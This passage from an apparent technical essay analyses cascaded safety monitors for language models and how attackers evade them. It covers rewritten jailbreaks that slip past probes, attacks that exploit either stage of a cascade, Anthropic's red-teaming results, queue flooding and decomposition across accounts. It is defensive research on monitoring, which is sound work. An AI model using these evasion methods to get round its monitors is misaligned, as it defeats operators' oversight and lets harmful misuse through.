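| AlphaEvolve's final probe | 11.28% | 27.61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.74% | 20.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.64% | 33.87% |

The rolling-window probe missed far fewer known jailbreaks than Flash did, but twice as many rewritten ones. An operator who had tested only known jailbreaks would have wrongly concluded that the probe was harder to evade.

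These rewritten attacks were not tailored to the probe. In an earlier version of the test, the attacking model had ten turns, with feedback after each on whether it had got past the monitor. This worked no better than ten independent first turns, so Kramár and colleagues used a single turn for the main results. Using AlphaEvolve to improve the attacking model's instructions raised its success rate per turn from 20% to 26%. At 26%, ten independent tries would succeed at least once 95% of the time if every request were equally easy to disguise. The true figure is lower because some requests are much harder to disguise than others.

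Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adapts the attack to the defence. They cite researchers who argue that a significant reduction is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible, and they suggest combining probes with measures that operate on users instead of single prompts.

### Independent errors give attackers more choice

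A cascade can outperform its own second stage on fixed test data because the two stages make different mistakes, but this difference can be a weakness against an attacker. If the cascade clears whatever its first stage does not escalate, an attack succeeds by evading either stage. Suppose each stage misses five of 100 attack methods. If both miss the same five, five methods defeat the cascade, but if they have no misses in common, ten do. An attacker needs only one such method, and lowering the second stage's threshold does not block the methods that evade the first stage.

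Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned in 2025 that if attacks on the first stage of their cascades are easier to find, even a small loss of quality in that stage on ordinary data could give an attacker a significant advantage. They could not settle the question with their test data, because the people who wrote the attacks had targeted other Claude models and knew nothing about the probes. The researchers thought that probes might do worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because a probe is built into the model that the attacker is trying to manipulate.

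Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, an announcement of the later production system, is more optimistic. It argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. Neither document compares how well a probe and a separate classifier withstand attackers who adapt to each. The results on Llama and Mistral show that at least some probes are easy to evade.

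### Red-teaming four Anthropic systems

The best evidence about determined attackers comes from Anthropic's red-teaming, in which the company paid people to break its safeguards. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues gave participants eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and asked for a single method that would make the guarded model answer all of them. The maximum reward was between $25,000 and $35,000. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer on a checklist of key information. A method that worked on six or more questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

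| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Time to discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 27 hours on average for four that worked on all eight questions |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 100 hours for one that worked on all eight |
| Cascade of two language models | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 33 hours on average |
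| Probe, then probe and language model | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 30 hours |

The production system, in the last row, had the lowest rate. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on it, roughly a working year for one person, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that worked on all eight questions. They found a vulnerability in each of the other systems in less than 30 hours.

These rates are based on very few events. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the rates of all the other systems. If the production system and the original pair of classifiers were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the production system about 15% of the time. The same comparison with the cascade of two language models gives about 50%.

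The three newer systems, which all check the prompt and reply together, had a combined eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the original pair. A gap this large in their favour would arise by chance about 4.5% of the time. The evidence that checking the prompt and reply together helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that adding a probe helps. The red-teaming gave no sign that the probe weakened the system, but it was too small to rule that out. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues do not report whether the one successful method evaded the probe or was escalated and then cleared.

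Before testing the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their checklists, and raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks while lowering them for narrower ones. The samples probably helped the attackers prepare, which would have made the test harder for the newer systems. But the new questions might have been harder or easier to get answered, so the size and direction of the overall effect are unknown.

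The success rate per attempt is also a poor guide to whether a persistent attacker will succeed. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 red-teamers tried to make versions of GPT-5-Mini follow instructions that conflicted with higher-priority ones. Against a version with extra training and an output monitor, only 0.2% of attempts succeeded, but the red-teamers made an average of 43 attempts per task and succeeded on 7.1% of tasks. Without the monitor, they succeeded on 11.7% of tasks. Anthropic's attempts are not independent trials either, since one person may submit hundreds of variations while developing a single method.

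A bounty programme can miss weaknesses that better-equipped attackers would find. Participants in the programme made 569,000 attempts against the cascade of two language models without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the programme then found several, using automated tools and what Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe as substantial effort. The failure to find a universal jailbreak for the production system, in about a third as many attempts, is therefore weak evidence that none exists. During development and red-teaming, Anthropic also found that bugs in the surrounding software could create effective jailbreaks, however good the classifiers were.

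Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the UK AI Security Institute eventually jailbroke every system it tested, but the time required varied greatly. For some models, it rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. More capable models were hardly any harder to jailbreak, and Davies attributes the increase to work on safeguards. By this standard, a good cascade makes an attack take more effort, giving the operator more time and more chances to notice the attacker.

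### Certified stages do not make a certified cascade

Some image classifiers come with a proof that small changes to a particular image cannot change their answer. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proved that a cascade of such classifiers can lack this protection.

These cascades run several classifiers in order and use the answer of the first one that can certify its answer for the given image. If none can, the cascade uses the last classifier's answer. It reports the chosen classifier's certificate as a certificate for the whole cascade.

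Suppose the first classifier in a cascade labels an image "dog" but cannot certify the label, and the second labels it "cat" with a valid certificate. The cascade returns "cat" and certifies that no small change to the image can alter that label. An attacker then makes a small change that lets the first classifier certify "dog". The cascade now returns "dog" without using the second classifier, which would still label the image "cat". The attack works because each certificate covers only its own classifier's label, and not which classifier the cascade uses.

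On one set of handwritten digits, a cascade gave correct, certified answers for 96.3% of test images. Mangal and colleagues found small changes to the images that altered its answer on 88.7% of those, leaving 11.2% of the test set correct under attack. The best single classifier in the cascade was correct and certified on 95.5% of test images. On small colour photographs, the attack succeeded on only 3% to 18% of certified images. The cascades' accuracy under attack stayed a few points above the certified accuracy of their best single member, although a stronger attack might have lowered it further.

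Activation monitors have no such certificates, and text has no exact equivalent of a small change to an image. But a cascade of monitors can fail for the same reason, since a robust second stage doesn't help when the first stage doesn't call it.

Mangal and colleagues also proved that weighted voting keeps the protection. The ensemble certifies its answer only if the certified votes for it outnumber the certified votes for any alternative plus all the uncertified votes. With three equal votes, two certified votes for "cat" are enough, because the third classifier cannot overturn them even if it changes its answer. However, every classifier must run on every input, which removes the computational saving that a cascade is meant to provide.

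### Making the first stage harder to evade

The production system's combined score gives some of the benefit of voting on the exchanges that the probe escalates, but an attack can still lower the classifier's score enough to outweigh the probe's. With a refusal threshold of zero, an attack that lowers the classifier's logit to −10 succeeds unless the probe's logit exceeds 8.2. Refusing whenever either score is high would prevent a badly fooled classifier or probe from outweighing the other, but the system would then raise false alarms from both.

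Both rules apply only after escalation. To make the first stage harder to evade, an operator can use several different monitors there. *MAS-Shield* (2025), a defence for groups of cooperating agents, draws a few small checkers at random from a larger pool. If any of them votes to escalate, the response gets a full review; otherwise it proceeds. An attacker has to fool every selected checker without knowing which ones the system will select.

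If three checkers each catch 80% of attacks and make independent errors, at least one of them catches 99.2%. If each also escalates 5% of harmless traffic, together they escalate about 14%. Extra probes add negligible computation, but the second stage would run nearly three times as often. The benefit is also smaller if the checkers miss the same attacks, and probes trained on the same examples and the same layer may well miss mostly the same ones.

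### Checking a random share of unflagged traffic

An operator can also send a small random share of the exchanges that the probe does not flag to the second stage. Random checks rarely find an isolated attack, but they become effective against someone who keeps trying. Suppose the operator checks 1% of unflagged exchanges and the second stage recognises 90% of harmful ones. Each harmful attempt that evades the probe then has a 0.9% chance of detection, and for n attempts:

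chance of at least one detection = 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.90)ⁿ

| Harmful attempts by one user | 1 | 10 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one detection | 0.9% | 8.6% | 60% | 93% |

Running the second stage on 1% of the traffic that the probe doesn't escalate gives about a 60% chance of catching a user who makes 100 harmful attempts. If the probe already escalates 5.5% of traffic, this raises the number of second-stage runs by about 17%.

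The formula assumes that the second stage has an independent 90% chance of recognising each attempt. If it instead always recognises nine attack methods out of ten, it will never catch an attacker who uses only the tenth. Across all attackers, the chance of detection after 100 attempts is then 57%, almost the same as before, but more attempts can never raise it above 90%. Detection may also come too late, since the first harmful answer could be the one the attacker needed.

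False alarms accumulate in the same way. If the second stage wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges, a harmless user with 10,000 unflagged exchanges has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm from the random checks. An operator should therefore treat a single detection as a reason to examine the account, not as proof of misuse.

Attackers must not be able to tell which exchanges the operator will check. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explicitly assumes this in a scheme for catching people who smuggle a model's weights out through its replies. Attackers who could predict or alter the selection would use only the unchecked messages. Each resubmitted request gives the operator another chance to catch the attacker, so random checks avoid the weakness of the randomly chosen thresholds that Kramár and colleagues warn against.

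The same arithmetic supports audits of companies that secretly run a less accurate version of the model they promised. The test in *IMMACULATE* (2026) detects between 1.3% and 10.3% of requests processed at reduced precision, with a false positive rate of one in 100,000. The paper treats a 1% detection rate per request as enough, because an auditor can test many requests to the same company. An attacker who uses a chatbot can instead spread 100 attempts over 100 accounts. At a 1% detection rate, the operator still has a 60% chance of detecting at least one attempt, but may then block only one of the 100 accounts.

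### Adding up evidence across requests and accounts

Random checks treat each request separately, so they can miss a decomposition attack, which splits a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that monitors should keep a record of each user's requests and judge them together. They found that the activations a model produced for parts of a divided task were close to those for harmless questions, whereas activations for ordinary jailbreaks were close to those for openly harmful questions. A better probe for single prompts might therefore help very little against decomposition attacks.

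A monitor can detect a task divided across many requests by keeping a running sum of the evidence from each account. Suppose each part of the task yields 0.1 nats of evidence on average, and the operator wants to flag no more than one in 100,000 harmless accounts. The alarm threshold is then about 11.5 nats, which the sum would reach after about 115 requests. An attacker who changes accounts every 20 requests would accumulate only about 2 nats on each. Identity or payment checks make new accounts harder to obtain, but they also inconvenience honest users.

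*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) instead combines evidence from different accounts. A language model first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then groups the request with similar ones from other users by comparing it with a summary of each group, which takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier request. If the highest suspicion scores in a group add up to more than a threshold, a language model examines the related requests together. Several moderately suspicious requests can therefore trigger a check even if none would do so alone.

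In simulated traffic, this monitor caught attacks spread over several accounts about 30% earlier than a standard monitor and added almost no delay for about 99% of requests. A team with full access to the monitor then spent two months trying to defeat it, which led to improvements. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variations of the same attack on different accounts. This is encouraging for cascades because an attacker who makes repeated attempts to find a weakness in the first stage also produces a group of similar requests that this kind of monitor can detect.

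Misuse was much more common in these simulations than it is likely to be in practice. The simulations had at most 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. If ten exchanges in a million are harmful, the ratio is about 100,000 to one. The monitor's advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew, so its value at that ratio is uncertain. The first stage was a language model that scored every request. A probe could supply the suspicion scores with much less computation, but Brown, Bhargav and colleagues did not test one in that role.

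### Limiting escalation

Defending against flooding requires a limit on how much of the second stage's capacity each account can use. This is safer than a limit on total escalations, which protects the computing budget but can help the attacker, because harmful requests that arrive after the limit is reached go unchecked. With a limit for each account, an attacker who exceeds it uses up only that account's share, and the monitor can then slow the account down or send it for review. Honest specialists would reach the limit more often than other users, because a virologist's questions, for example, are much more likely to trigger a weapons probe. The operator may therefore need higher limits for verified professionals.

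The operator must also decide which exchanges to check when there are too many. If it checks the highest scores first, an attacker can fill the queue with blatantly suspicious requests so that a subtler one goes unchecked. Choosing at random avoids this by giving every exchange the same chance of a check, which would be 80% in the earlier example, with 75,000 escalated exchanges and capacity for 60,000. The operator could also use most of the capacity for the highest scores and the rest for a random selection.

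When exchanges remain unchecked because the second stage has no time for them, the operator can withhold the answers, which delays honest users, or release them, which lets attacks through. As a compromise, the operator could have a weaker model answer these requests, as Anthropic already does with an older model for most requests that its classifiers block on Fable. Flooding would then give honest users worse answers for a while without giving the attacker access to the stronger model.
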